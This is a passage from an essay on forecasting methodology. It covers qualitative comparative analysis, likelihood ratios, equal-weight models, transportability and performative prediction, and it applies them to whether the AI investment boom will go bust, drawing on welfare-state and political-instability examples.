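These measures also apply to the arms-race counts. In Wallace's data, an arms race has a consistency of 0.82 as a condition for war and a coverage of 0.88, because 23 of his 26 wars followed one. In Miller's data, the figures are 0.21 and 0.10. For countries, firms and other groups, Rubinson and Ragin treat a consistency below 0.80 as a sign that a combination doesn't reliably produce the outcome. Allison's rising powers, with 12 wars in 16 cases, would have a consistency of 0.75.

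Sometimes a row contains both successes and failures, as with C and E among the eight invented technologies. QCA users call this a contradiction. Rubinson and Ragin tell researchers to return to such cases and check whether one was miscoded or whether a missing condition separates them. This is good advice for explaining past cases but risky for forecasting, because a researcher who knows the outcomes can keep revising the codes until every contradiction disappears. The improved fit is then little evidence that the rule will predict new cases.

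### Shortening the table into a rule

The next step, minimization, compares pairs of rows that led to the outcome. If two such rows differ in only one condition, that condition made no difference in that setting, and the software drops it. Ireland's row differs from Austria's only in lacking a strong left party, so the two merge into "strong unions, a corporatist system and homogeneity." Belgium's row differs from Austria's only in lacking homogeneity, so those two merge into "a strong left party, strong unions and a corporatist system." Nothing more drops out. With P for the left party, U for unions, C for corporatism, S for homogeneity and W for a strong welfare state, and with a dot for "and" and a plus sign for "or," the rule is

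P·U·C + U·C·S → W

QCA users call each combination a recipe. Six countries fit each of these two recipes, and all of them have strong welfare states, so each recipe has a consistency of 1. Each covers six of the seven successes, and together they cover all seven. Belgium fits only the recipe with the left party, and Ireland fits only the one with homogeneity.

This rule is the complex solution, which uses only rows that contain cases. For the parsimonious solution, the software may also treat any empty row as a success if that makes the rule shorter. Here it only needs to assume that a country with strong unions and a corporatist system, but neither a strong left party nor homogeneity, would also have had a strong welfare state. The rule then shortens to U·C → W, which still fits all sixteen countries. For the intermediate solution, the researcher accepts only assumptions that agree with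 existing theory. A researcher who expects left parties and homogeneity to promote welfare spending would hesitate to assume that a country without either would still have a strong welfare state, so in this example the intermediate solution is the same as the complex one.

The solutions can differ much more than this. *QCA extensions*, a chapter of an online guide to the method, gives an example in which the rule has three recipes of two or three conditions each. When the software is allowed to use the empty rows, the rule shrinks to two recipes of one condition each.

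Methodologists disagree about which solution to believe. Rubinson and Ragin generally prefer the intermediate one when earlier research offers some expectations, and often find the parsimonious one too simple. Baumgartner (2014), in *Parsimony and Causality*, argues that only the most parsimonious rules can reflect causes, though he concedes that standard QCA often needs untenable assumptions to reach them. This dispute is mainly about explanation, but the choice also matters for forecasting because it determines the prediction for a country unlike any in the table.

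### Combinations, alternatives and failures

A checklist that adds up points lets any condition stand in for any other. A points total can't represent Downing's theory of the origins of liberal democracy in early modern Europe, which Baumgartner and Ambühl describe in *Causal Modeling with Multi-Value and Fuzzy-Set Coincidence Analysis*. In his account, a country needed a history of medieval constitutional government and also had to avoid a military revolution, the shift to large and expensive armies. Any one of four things could let it avoid that shift: geography that deterred invaders, commercial wealth, resources from abroad or foreign alliances.

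Suppose someone turned this into a five-point checklist. Under Downing's theory, a country with all four protections but no constitutional history would not become a liberal democracy, even though it would score 4 out of 5. A country with the constitutional history and a single alliance would become one with a score of only 2. QCA can express both parts of the theory because it allows for conditions that work only in combination and for several routes to the same result. It cannot find the whole chain in one analysis because it studies one outcome at a time. Baumgartner introduced a related method, Coincidence Analysis, in 2009 to remove that restriction.

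The eight invented technologies show how counting and QCA can disagree about the same cases. Counting gave the rule "two or more conditions means a bust," which is wrong only about E. In QCA, the row shared by C and E has a consistency of 0.5, which is below the threshold. The remaining rows all have pure-play shares and novice investors, with or without debt, so the recipe is "pure-play shares and novices," which misses only C. Each rule is right about seven of the eight technologies. But for a new technology with pure-play shares, heavy debt and few novices, the counting rule predicts a bust and the recipe doesn't apply.

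A recipe can be almost perfectly consistent and still account for little of the outcome. Rubinson and Ragin analyzed interviews with 39 Mexican women whom the United States had sent back after they crossed the border without authorization. Women with little education, no job, strong ties to the United States and long experience of crossing nearly all intended to try again, which gave a consistency of 0.99. But coverage was 0.27, and only six of the 39 women clearly fit the description. When the researchers added two conditions about how hard the last crossing had been, the intermediate solution had four recipes. The original recipe, used as a warning sign, would have missed most of the women who planned to cross again.

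QCA also analyzes the absence of an outcome separately from its presence. A factor may be necessary for an outcome without being enough to produce it, as HIV infection is for AIDS, so the conditions that prevent an outcome may be quite different from those that cause it. Collier (2014), in *Set-Theoretic Comparative Methods*, criticizes QCA's procedures but calls this idea indispensable and credits the method's developers with showing why.

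In the welfare table, minimizing the rows without a strong welfare state gives three recipes for failure. Each combines the lack of a strong left party with the lack of two of the other three conditions. Simply negating the rule for success would give a different result, in which weak unions alone are enough to prevent a strong welfare state. The table can't support that claim, because none of its countries had both weak unions and a strong left party.

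### Rows without cases

The success and failure recipes together cover exactly the seven rows that contain countries, so they give no prediction for a country in any of the other nine. The sixteen countries could in principle have filled all sixteen rows, but real conditions tend to occur together, and nine of the countries fall in just two rows. A fifth condition would double the table to 32 rows, and the sixteen countries could fill at most half of them.

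The number of possible rules grows much faster than the number of rows. Three yes-or-no conditions make eight rows, and since each row can lead to success or failure, there are 2^8, or 256, different rules. Four conditions make sixteen rows and allow 65,536 rules. The sixteen countries settle the outcome in seven of those rows, and the other nine leave 2^9, or 512, rules that fit every country. Exactly half of those rules predict success for any given empty row, so the sixteen countries give no guidance about it without some further assumption.

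*Crisp-Set Qualitative Comparative Analysis (csQCA), Contradictions and Consistency Benchmarks for Model Specification* (Marx and Dusa, 2011) tests the assumption that a badly chosen set of conditions will produce contradictions and low consistency. But a contradiction can appear only when two cases share a row. An eight-condition checklist, like the one on which AI scores 8 out of 8, has 256 rows. If coin tosses decided all eight codes for each of sixteen cases, there would be about a 62 percent chance that no two cases shared a row. Consistency would then be perfect even if the outcomes were random too. Perfect consistency with many conditions and few cases is therefore weak evidence that the conditions were well chosen.

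Carsten Schneider and Claudius Wagemann propose enhanced standard analysis, which restricts what analysts may assume about empty rows by ruling out assumptions that contradict a finding that some condition is necessary. In the welfare table, every country with a strong welfare state had strong unions. An analyst who concluded that strong unions are necessary could not then assume that a country with weak unions would succeed. Cooper and Glaesser argue in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity* that this procedure creates its own problems, and Thiem (2015) also criticizes it in *Standards of Good Practice and the Methodology of Necessary Conditions*. In the welfare example, the restriction would make the rule depend on a claim of necessity drawn from the same seven successes.

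### Altered cases and random conditions

To test how far the welfare rule depended on individual countries, Hug removed each one in turn and repeated the analysis. The rule stayed the same 14 times out of 16. Removing Ireland took homogeneity out of the rule, and removing Belgium took out the left party. When he removed two countries at a time, the rule changed for 29 of the 120 possible pairs.

He then kept all 16 countries and reversed the outcome code for one at a time, as if a coder had made a mistake. The rule changed in 4 of the 16 tests. When he reversed Japan's code, for example, homogeneity combined with weak unions, a weak left party and no corporatist system became another route to a strong welfare state. With two codes reversed, the rule changed more than 60 percent of the time. Hug thinks errors on this scale are realistic. His earlier reanalysis of studies of civil war and social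 protest estimated that up to 20 percent of the outcome codes were wrong. Researchers who code past wars for a checklist should expect similar errors.

Krogslund and colleagues repeated three published fuzzy-set studies with many different thresholds to test the settings that users choose. One study, which explained welfare spending in South Korea with three conditions, produced nine different rules across all the settings. At one setting, the number of rules the analysis could produce more than doubled when the crossover point moved by up to 2.5 percent. In a study of rapid trade reform in Latin America, raising the consistency threshold from 0.75 to 0.77 added weak economic growth to the result.

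Their more worrying test added a random number to each study as an extra condition. QCA included the random condition in at least one recipe in 75.2 percent of the runs for South Korea, 99 percent for Latin America and 100 percent for a study of fifteen European governments. They drew the thresholds from the whole range between 0 and 1, including many that no careful user would choose, so these percentages aren't the error rates to expect in practice. But minimization itself causes the problem, as the welfare table shows. Suppose every country tosses a coin, and the result becomes a fifth condition. Ireland is alone in its row, so no matching country with the opposite toss can show that the coin made no difference. The complex solution must then include the coin in the recipe that covers Ireland, and the same is true of Belgium. The parsimonious rule can still omit it, since U·C fits all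 sixteen countries however the coins land.

*Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Braumoeller, 2015) adapts a permutation test to QCA. The test shuffles the outcomes among the cases many times to see how often chance produces as good a result. Braumoeller also corrected for the number of combinations that QCA examines. When he reexamined a study of protest movements in the Arab Spring, he found that even very strong QCA results could plausibly be due to chance.

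A rough calculation for the welfare table shows why the correction matters. If the seven successes fell on the sixteen countries at random, the chance that all six countries with a strong left party, strong unions and a corporatist system would succeed is 10 in 11,440, or about 1 in 1,100. But that combination was found by searching the 80 that four conditions can make when each is present, absent or ignored. Multiplying by 80, the simplest correction and a cautious one, raises the chance to 7 percent.

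Collier reports that two defenders of QCA, Ragin and Benoît Rihoux, argued in 2004 that a test based on hypothetical data did not suit the method. Rohlfing and Schneider (2014), who also defend QCA, accept that its results need robustness tests and that few studies include them, but they see this as a problem with how researchers use the method, not with the method itself. They also think that analysts who know their cases well will draw more credible conclusions than software alone. Better knowledge should reduce coding errors, but it can't add a second case like Ireland, so a random or irrelevant condition could still end up in the complex rule.

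Baumgartner and Thiem disagree with both camps in *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested* (2017). They argue that testing QCA requires artificial data, because otherwise the tester doesn't know the true causes, but that earlier simulations were flawed. A QCA rule can be correct even if it includes only some of the causes, as may happen when data are limited. A fair test would therefore check whether the causal claims the rule does support are true.

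Arel-Bundock (2022), in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, accepted this standard and still found serious problems. He generated hundreds of thousands of data sets from a known causal model with four conditions and one outcome, varied the number of cases from 20 to 300, and inserted up to three wrong observations. When QCA offered several rules, he graded only the best one. With 20 correct cases, one wrong case and a consistency threshold of 0.75, about 30 percent of the causal claims were false. With three wrong cases, about 60 percent were. Adding cases lowered the share of false claims at that threshold, but with a threshold of 1, a single error among 300 observations still made about 38 percent of the claims false.

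Even with error-free data, recovering the complete model usually required more than 70 cases, and more than 300 when some combinations were more common than others. Half of the 199 QCA articles that Arel-Bundock surveyed had fewer than 63 cases. He calls it a "double bind" that small data sets leave out combinations that matter, while large ones are harder to keep free of mistakes.

Baumgartner and Thiem's standard suits the search for causes better than it suits forecasting. Suppose an outcome occurs only when exactly one of two conditions, A and B, is present, and no past case had both. A parsimonious analysis could then produce the rule "A or B." Each condition is a cause in some circumstances, so the rule meets their standard, but it wrongly predicts the outcome for a new case with both. A forecast for a technology that has more of the conditions on a checklist than any earlier one could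 be wrong for the same reason.

### Applying the rule to a new case

Rubinson and Ragin describe QCA as a descriptive technique. They write that it doesn't infer the features of a wider population from a sample, and that researchers can draw causal conclusions only by studying the individual cases. On that view, the welfare rule summarizes sixteen countries and doesn't predict the outcome in a seventeenth. Other users want to generalize beyond their cases. In *Designing Research With Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*, Thomann and Maggetti say a researcher should first settle external validity, or how far the findings apply beyond the cases studied. Hug objects that only a theory can show where a rule applies, so a rule derived from the cases alone lacks that information. Methodologists have also debated what it could mean for a recipe to "guarantee" an outcome, and *Qualitative Comparative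 Analysis and robust sufficiency* is an attempt to define it.

A rule with a consistency of 1 can still fail in the next case. All six countries with a strong left party, strong unions and a corporatist system had strong welfare states. The Wilson interval, used earlier for Allison's 12 wars in 16 rivalries, gives a range of about 61 to 100 percent for the underlying rate. For a row with a single case, such as Ireland's, the range is about 21 to 100 percent. Both ranges assume that the analyst picked the combination before seeing the outcomes. Here the analyst picked it afterward, so the real uncertainty is greater.

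Hug's exercise of removing one country at a time can also serve as cross-validation. With the complex solution, the success and failure recipes classify twelve of the omitted countries correctly and none wrongly. The other four, Ireland, Belgium, Japan and New Zealand, get no prediction because each is the only country in its row.

The parsimonious solution gives more predictions, but some can be wrong. If the data leave out New Zealand, the only country with strong unions and none of the other conditions, the shortest rule becomes "strong unions," which would wrongly predict a strong welfare state there.

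A temporal hold-out would be a stricter test. The analyst would fix the cut-offs, the consistency threshold and the choice of solution on older cases, then report how many later cases the rule got right, got wrong and didn't cover. Leaving out the uncovered cases would make a rule look better than it is. Survey researchers with hundreds of respondents can set some aside for this, but someone studying sixteen welfare states or sixteen rising powers has few cases to spare, and holding one back may leave another row of the truth table without a case.

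For a new case in an empty row, the forecast depends entirely on the analyst's assumptions. For example, a country might have a strong left party and none of the other three conditions. Neither the complex nor the parsimonious solution predicts a strong welfare state there, but the rule "a strong left party, or strong unions with homogeneity" does, and it also fits all sixteen countries. Coding the sixteen more carefully wouldn't show which forecast is right, because none of them has this combination of conditions.

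AI may be in this position on several checklists. On Kedrosky's list of four forces, the railroads may be the only earlier case in AI's row. On a list of eight conditions, a score of 8 out of 8 puts AI in a single row out of 256. If no past technology had all eight, a forecaster who uses the total score is treating AI as a stronger version of the technologies that scored six or seven. That may be reasonable if each condition adds to the danger regardless of the others, but it is an assumption about a row with no past cases, and an analyst using QCA would have to state and defend it.

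An analyst could look for AI's actual row by using the three traits of past busts that Warren and Gildea checked. AI has pure-play shares and outside money but isn't yet building ahead of demand, so a count would give it two out of three. With QCA, the analyst would instead look at how earlier booms with those two traits but not the third turned out. Gildea's roughly 200 booms with a physical buildout may well include some of these. If analysts disagree about whether AI companies are now building ahead of demand, they could compare the outcomes in the rows with and without that trait.

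## From a score to a probability

If AI meets seven of the eight factors on a checklist built from past technology busts, a forecaster needs three more numbers to turn that score into a probability: how often comparable technologies went bust, how often the busts scored that high, and how often the other technologies did. The last number is usually missing. It is missing for Kedrosky's four forces because all his examples are bubbles.

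### Updating the odds

Bayes' rule combines the three numbers. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1, and 20 percent is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Write O for the outcome, S for the score and P(S | O) for the share of cases with the outcome that had the score. Then

P(S and O) = P(O) × P(S | O)

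P(S and not O) = P(not O) × P(S | not O)

Dividing the top line by the bottom one gives the odds of the outcome among cases that have the score:

odds after = odds before × [P(S | O) ÷ P(S | not O)]

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more often the score appears in cases with the outcome than in cases without it. A ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, even if the score is high.

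Suppose 80 percent of busts and 30 percent of survivors scored seven or more, a ratio of 2.67. If the base rate of busts is 50 percent, a score that high raises the odds of a bust from 1 to 2.67, which is a probability of 2.67 ÷ 3.67, or 73 percent. If the base rate is 20 percent, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.67, which is a probability of 40 percent. Counting cases also gives 40 percent. Out of 100 technologies, 16 of the 20 busts and 24 of the 80 survivors score high, so 16 of the 40 high scorers are busts.

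Rules usually do worse on new cases than on the ones that produced them. If the two rates weaken to 60 and 40 percent, the ratio drops to 1.5 and the probabilities become 60 percent and 27 percent. Medicine has good data on such losses. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a test of 104 models of cardiovascular disease, whose median c-statistic was 0.76 on the data that produced them and 0.64 on new patients. The c-statistic is the chance that a random patient with the disease scored higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The invented rates of 80 and 30 percent correspond to 0.75, and 60 and 40 percent to 0.60, so the invented drop of 0.15 is slightly larger than the 0.12 drop in the medians.

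The likelihood ratio for arms races fell much further, from about 13 in Wallace's data to 2.8 in Miller's. In Wallace's data, an arms race preceded 23 of the 26 wars and 5 of the 73 other disputes. Miller's ratio raises the base rate of war in Miller's data from 8.6 percent to the 21 percent already reported. Wallace's ratio would have raised it to 55 percent.

The base rate and the ratio have to come from the same set of cases. Gildea's study gives a bust rate of 75 percent for booms with a physical buildout and about 19 percent for all technologies. A ratio of 2.67 raises these to 89 and 38 percent. But if "needs a physical buildout" is also one of the eight factors, a forecaster who starts from 75 percent has already counted it. That forecaster has to remove the factor from the list and calculate the ratio using only booms with a buildout.

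The ratio also depends on which scores the forecaster groups together. Among the eight invented technologies described earlier, all four busts and one of the four survivors scored two or more, a ratio of 4. For a score of exactly two, the ratio is 2. For a score of three, it is infinite because no survivor scored three. The forecast would then be certain, and four survivors are too few cases to justify that. A common fix is to add half a case to every count, which lowers the ratio for a score of three to 5.

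### Combining the factors

A forecaster could also work out a likelihood ratio for each factor and multiply them. This is correct only if the factors are independent of each other within the busts and within the survivors. Suppose each factor appears in 60 percent of busts and 30 percent of survivors. A factor then has a ratio of 2 if present and 40 ÷ 70, or 0.57, if absent. With seven factors present and one absent, the combined ratio is 2⁷ × 0.57, or about 73, which raises a base rate of 20 percent to 95 percent.

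But if the seven always occur together, they carry no more information than one of them. The ratio is then 2 × 0.57, or 1.14, and the probability rises from the base rate of 20 percent to 22 percent. Real factors fall somewhere in between.

Adding up points amounts to doing this multiplication with the same ratio for every factor, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Statisticians would normally prefer to fit a regression, which estimates from the data how much each factor matters and allows for overlap between factors. The best statistical argument for simple checklists is that the fitted weights often don't improve the forecasts.

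*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared predictions from human judges, fitted weights and equal weights. The table shows how well each set of predictions correlated with what happened, where 1 is perfect. The weights were fitted on one part of the sample and the correlations calculated on another.

| What was predicted | Cases and factors | Judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases |
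|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | .28 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades (Illinois judges) | 90 students, 10 factors | .33 | .60 | .57 |
| First-year grades (Oregon judges) | the same 90 students | .37 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 111 students, 3 factors | .19 | .48 | .38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges in all four rows and better than the fitted weights in three. Two of those three rows use the same students, so the comparison with fitted weights is better counted as two wins and one loss. Weights that Dawes and a colleague drew at random, keeping only the direction of each factor, also predicted better than the judges in all four rows.

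Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, explains why the weights matter so little. If a single standardized factor has a best weight of 0.9 and the analyst uses 0.8, the loss is the square of the error, 0.01, or 1 percent of the variation in the outcome. Fitted weights also pick up accidents of the sample, and one odd case can change them a lot. Equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't estimated from the sample.

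The finding holds only under certain conditions. The analyst must know whether each factor makes the outcome more or less likely, and Wainer would discard any factor whose direction is in doubt. Wainer's argument also works best when the factors are of roughly similar importance and tend to rise together. The factors must be on a common scale, and yes-or-no answers are not. On a standardized scale, a yes on a factor that 10 percent of cases have counts 1.67 times as much as a yes on a factor that half of them have, but a checklist gives both one point. Finally, the cases must be few. Dawes estimates that fitted weights start to do better at 15 to 20 cases per factor, which is 120 to 160 cases for an eight-factor list. Fitted weights did better on the patient data, which had 78 cases per factor. With sixteen rivalries or eight technologies, equal weights are the sensible choice.

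Studies disagree about how often the conditions hold. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, ran large comparisons of prediction methods on real and artificial data and favored simple weights in almost every situation a social scientist would meet. *Simpler Isn't Better*, a partial replication of their study, restricted the simulations to values plausible for social science and favored regression, except where researchers have strong prior knowledge of how the factors relate. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) describes a compromise that starts from equal weights and penalizes departures from them when fitting the data.

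Election forecasts are closer to historical checklists, since there are so few elections. Graefe (2015), in *Improving forecasts using equally weighted predictors*, gave equal weights to the factors in each of nine published models of American presidential elections. Over the ten elections from 1976 to 2012, this reduced the error of six models, and the average reduction across all nine was 5 percent. A single equally weighted model with all 27 factors had an error 48 percent below that of the typical regression, so most of the gain came from including every factor. Some of the gain may be hindsight, as the researchers who chose the factors would have known the results of many of these elections.

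Short lists can also perform as well as machine learning. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) scored defendants with whole-number points based only on age and missed court dates. They estimated that the rule would release 84 percent of defendants before trial, compared with the 69 percent judges released, while the share who failed to appear would rise only from 13.3 to 13.6 percent. A model with 64 factors did no better. However, they set the points using a random third of 165,000 cases and tested the rule on the rest, which came from the same city and years.

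Simplicity may help more when the setting changes. Suppose a model includes an interaction, such as extra danger when debt and novices occur together, and only a fraction *A* of that effect remains in the new setting. The model is then off by 1 − *A* of the original effect, and a model without the interaction is off by *A*. Leaving the interaction out therefore gives a lower squared error whenever *A* is below one half. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, prove a general version of this and add that the error from estimating the interaction with few cases further favors the simple rule. But this does not protect a simple rule from changes in the simple relation itself.

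Equal weights also don't make up for a badly chosen list. Dawes fixed the direction of each factor in advance. A historian who picks eight factors after studying the busts has already fitted the list to them, and giving each factor one point doesn't undo that. Dawes's correlations measure how well a rule ranks cases. Even if a list ranked technologies well, forecasters would still need the likelihood ratio and the base rate to put a probability on AI.

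### Carrying a rule to a new population

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use "transportability" to mean that a causal finding from one population can validly be applied to another. They imagine a researcher who wants to use the result of a Los Angeles trial in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well at any given age in both cities, the researcher can take the Los Angeles result for each age and average the results, weighting each by that age's share of New York's population. Suppose the treatment helps 10 percent of young people and 30 percent of old people. It would then help 16 percent of people in a city that is 70 percent young, and 22 percent in a city that is 40 percent young.

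Their general method is to draw a diagram of what causes what, then mark every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two places. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that its mechanism is the same in both, and somebody has to defend that assumption. Formal rules then determine whether the old results, together with observations of the new population, are enough to work out the answer. If every variable is marked, none of the old results carry over.

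How to update a checklist's forecast depends on which rates stay the same. In the earlier example, the base rate was 20 percent, and 40 percent of high scorers and about 7 percent of low scorers went bust. If the factors cause busts, these two rates may well hold for new technologies. Now suppose that 80 percent of technologies score high today, up from 40 percent, perhaps because almost any new firm can sell shares. The base rate rises to 33 percent, but a high scorer's risk is still 40 percent. The likelihood ratio falls from 2.67 to 1.33, because 72 percent of survivors now score high. A forecaster who combined the new base rate with the old ratio would get 57 percent, which is much too high.

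### Values outside the range of past cases

AI may have more of a factor, such as borrowing, than any earlier technology had. Yes-or-no coding hides this, because a boom that borrows a little more than usual and one that borrows ten times as much both get a yes. Totals have a similar problem. AI scores 8 out of 8 on Goldfarb and Kirsch's scale, and to work out a ratio for that score, a forecaster needs past technologies that also scored 8, including some that survived.

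Without such cases, the ratio is unknown, and the forecaster has to use the one from the nearest scores. The true ratio could be higher, if more of a factor means more danger. It could also be below 1. For example, modest government support might encourage speculation, while support on a huge scale might amount to a guarantee that the government won't let the industry fail. Lin and colleagues similarly note that the best straight line through a curved relation depends on which part of the range the data cover. A slope estimated from small booms may be wrong for a very large one even if the underlying economics are the same.

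### Factors that mean something else for AI

In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the Los Angeles researchers record language skill because they have no data on age. Skill does not affect how people respond to the treatment and only stands in for age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, then even accurate measurements will give the same score to New Yorkers and Angelenos of different ages, who respond differently to the treatment.

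Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that read hip X-rays for fractures and had a c-statistic of 0.78. The c-statistic fell to 0.52 when researchers compared only patients who were similar in age, pain and other personal characteristics, and whose scans were done on similar machines with similar order priority. The model had relied heavily on differences in these characteristics of patients and scans to predict fractures.

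"Novice investors" may be a stand-in of this sort. In the London electrical boom of 1882, a novice was someone who bought shares on two weeks' credit. Today a novice might be someone whose pension fund holds technology shares, who is equally inexperienced but far less likely to panic or default. Changes like this usually move the likelihood ratio toward 1. If half of the codes were no better than coin tosses, rates of 80 and 30 percent would become 65 and 40 percent, and the ratio would fall from 2.67 to about 1.6.

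### Relations that change over time

A rule can keep its ability to rank cases while its probabilities become badly wrong. One example is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report its results for 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6 percent of patients would die, and 4.1 percent did. By the end, it predicted 7.6 percent, and 2.8 percent died. Its c-statistic, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline. Surgery had improved for everyone, but the model was still based on the old death rates.

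A checklist can become less accurate when the base rate shifts while the likelihood ratio stays the same. Central banks that lend freely in a panic might make every bust less likely, whatever its score. The old ratio would still be right, but the prior odds would be too high. The ratio itself can also weaken, as when a warning sign from the age of canals has nothing to do with how firms now raise money. Researchers found that a well-known model of political instability lost accuracy on later years. The forecaster needs new base rates for the first problem and new factors for the second. Telling the two problems apart takes recent cases with known outcomes, which a forecaster of AI lacks.

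### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change the event it predicts. In one study Dawes describes, couples recorded how often they made love and how often they argued, to predict marital happiness. One woman decided to divorce after she realized that she and her husband argued more often than they made love. *Performative Prediction* (2023) observes that traffic forecasts can change traffic in ways that make the forecasts wrong.

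In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered that a forecaster can allow for the reaction. Suppose a bust has a 70 percent chance if nobody forecasts it, and each 10 points of published probability makes lenders cautious enough to cut that chance by 4 points. Publishing 70 percent would lower the chance to 42 percent, making the forecast wrong, but publishing 50 percent would lower it to 50 percent, matching the forecast.

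This works if the reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. If a regulator steps in only when the forecast exceeds 50 percent, and thereby cuts the chance of a bust from 70 to 30 percent, no single number is correct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can still match outcomes on average if they randomize. In this example, choosing between forecasts of 50 and 51 percent by coin toss would produce busts half the time. The paper also shows that such forecasts can match outcomes perfectly on average yet explain none of the variation in them. The method needs many forecasts to learn how people react, and there is only one AI boom to learn from.

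The effect on the likelihood ratio depends on how people respond. In the example of 100 technologies, 16 of the 20 busts had high scores. If warnings avert half of those 16, only 8 of the 40 high scorers go bust. The ratio falls from 2.67 to 1.83, and the risk for a high scorer falls from 40 to 20 percent, so the checklist looks worse because people heeded it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the medical example of doctors who predict an illness in order to prevent it. If people respond by making the outcome more likely, the ratio rises and the checklist looks better than it is. Chan worries that forecasts of war between Washington and Beijing could make war more likely in this way.

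People may also respond to the factors themselves. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, once a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug companies rush to sell products that lower it, and cholesterol levels then change for reasons that did not exist during the trial. Similarly, regulators who took a bubble checklist seriously might restrict pure-play AI shares. This would lower AI's score by a point, but it would lower the risk of a bust only if those shares had been helping to cause one. If they were only a symptom, a low score would become weaker evidence against a bust, and its likelihood ratio would rise from below 1 toward 1.

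## What happened when retrospective models were used to forecast

Political scientists have more practice at forecasting with such models than anyone who studies technology booms, because nearly every year a civil war begins or a democracy falls somewhere. Their best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of academics. According to slides by the consultancy Parus Analytics, the Task Force has actively used forecasting models since about 2005.

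### Warnings of instability, two years ahead

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) lists the civil wars, mass killings, state collapses and reversals of democracy between 1955 and 2003 in every country with more than half a million people. It counts 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), so an episode began in fewer than 2 percent of country-years.

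Events this rare are hard to study in a plain sample, so the team borrowed a design that doctors use to study uncommon diseases. For each of the 117 onsets with usable data, they randomly drew three controls, which were stable countries from the same region and year. For example, they might compare an African country that broke down in 1969 with three African countries that were stable from 1965 to 1971, using 1967 data for all four. They drew the controls three times, and the results hardly changed.

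The resulting model has only four factors: the type of regime, infant mortality relative to the world average, major armed conflict in at least four neighboring countries, and state-led discrimination against a minority. Regime type matters most. A partial democracy split between uncompromising factions had more than 30 times the odds of instability of a full autocracy. The team also tried income, inequality, ethnic diversity, oil exports, inflation and many other variables, but none improved the model once it included the four factors. Neural networks did no better than the simple regression. According to Parus Analytics, the Task Force has collected 2,700 variables, of which only a few turned out to be important predictors.

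The team then asked how an analyst who had the model in 1994 would have done over the next ten years. They estimated the weights from data up to 1994, ranked all the stable countries by their risk for 1995, then added a year of data and repeated this each year through 2004. If the top fifth of each ranking counts as a warning, the model flagged 18 of the 21 onsets (86 percent) and gave false alarms in 233 of the 1,225 country-years without an onset (19 percent).

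Only 18 of the 251 warnings, or 7 percent, were followed by an onset, compared with 3 of the 995 country-years without a warning, or 0.3 percent. The warnings separated higher-risk from lower-risk countries very well, but nobody could use them to say that a particular country would collapse. As with arms races, a yes-or-no forecaster would have been right more often by always predicting peace (98 percent of the time) than by following the warnings (81 percent). A forecaster who gave every country with a warning a 7.2 percent chance and every other country 0.3 percent would have had a Brier score of 0.0158, against 0.0166 for giving every country the average rate of 1.7 percent. That is an improvement of about 5 percent, and it relies on rates the forecaster could have known only afterward. The ranking is more useful to an official who has the staff to watch 25 countries a year but not 125.

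In the test on all countries, the riskiest tenth had 14 onsets in about 125 country-years, or 11 percent. In the matched sample, 87 percent of the country-years in the riskiest tenth went on to an onset. That figure is much higher because the researchers drew three controls for each onset, so onsets made up a quarter of the sample.

The test was also less strict than it looks. Although the weights for each year came only from earlier data, the team had chosen the four factors, and details such as the threshold of four neighbors, using data that ran to 2003. Only four of the 21 onsets were missing from those data. The model gave warning of three of those four, a rate with a Wilson interval of 30 to 95 percent.

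One of the factors may also overlap with the outcome. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that coders look partly at low-level violence, such as the intimidation of voters, when they decide whether a country's politics is factional. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of protest and violence to the model. The effect of regime type hardly changed, so the factional label does not just measure violence. But coders who knew a country had later collapsed may still have been quicker to call its politics factional.

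### The same model on later years

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the Task Force model over a longer period. Its accuracy varied substantially over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the decade of the original test, and was relatively poor in more recent years. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, do not alone explain the decline.

Part of the decline could be overfitting, since the team had seen most of that decade when it chose the factors. But it had also seen the four decades before, and overfitting alone would have inflated the model's performance in those too. The peak fits better with Bowlsby and colleagues' explanation that the causes of instability change. They found similar problems in a model of nonviolent uprisings and in a model of armed conflict that a group at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) published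 in 2013.

PRIO's *Can We Predict Civil War?* gives a more favorable account of its researchers' own forecasts for 2010–2018. It reports a high forecast probability for most of the countries that had conflicts in those years, with false alarm rates of 0.6 and 3.5 percent at two thresholds. The model was less successful at predicting exactly when a war would break out. Much of the model's success could come from knowing which countries tend to have wars. Measuring how much it adds would require comparing it with a simple rule such as "countries that fought a civil war in the last ten years will have another."

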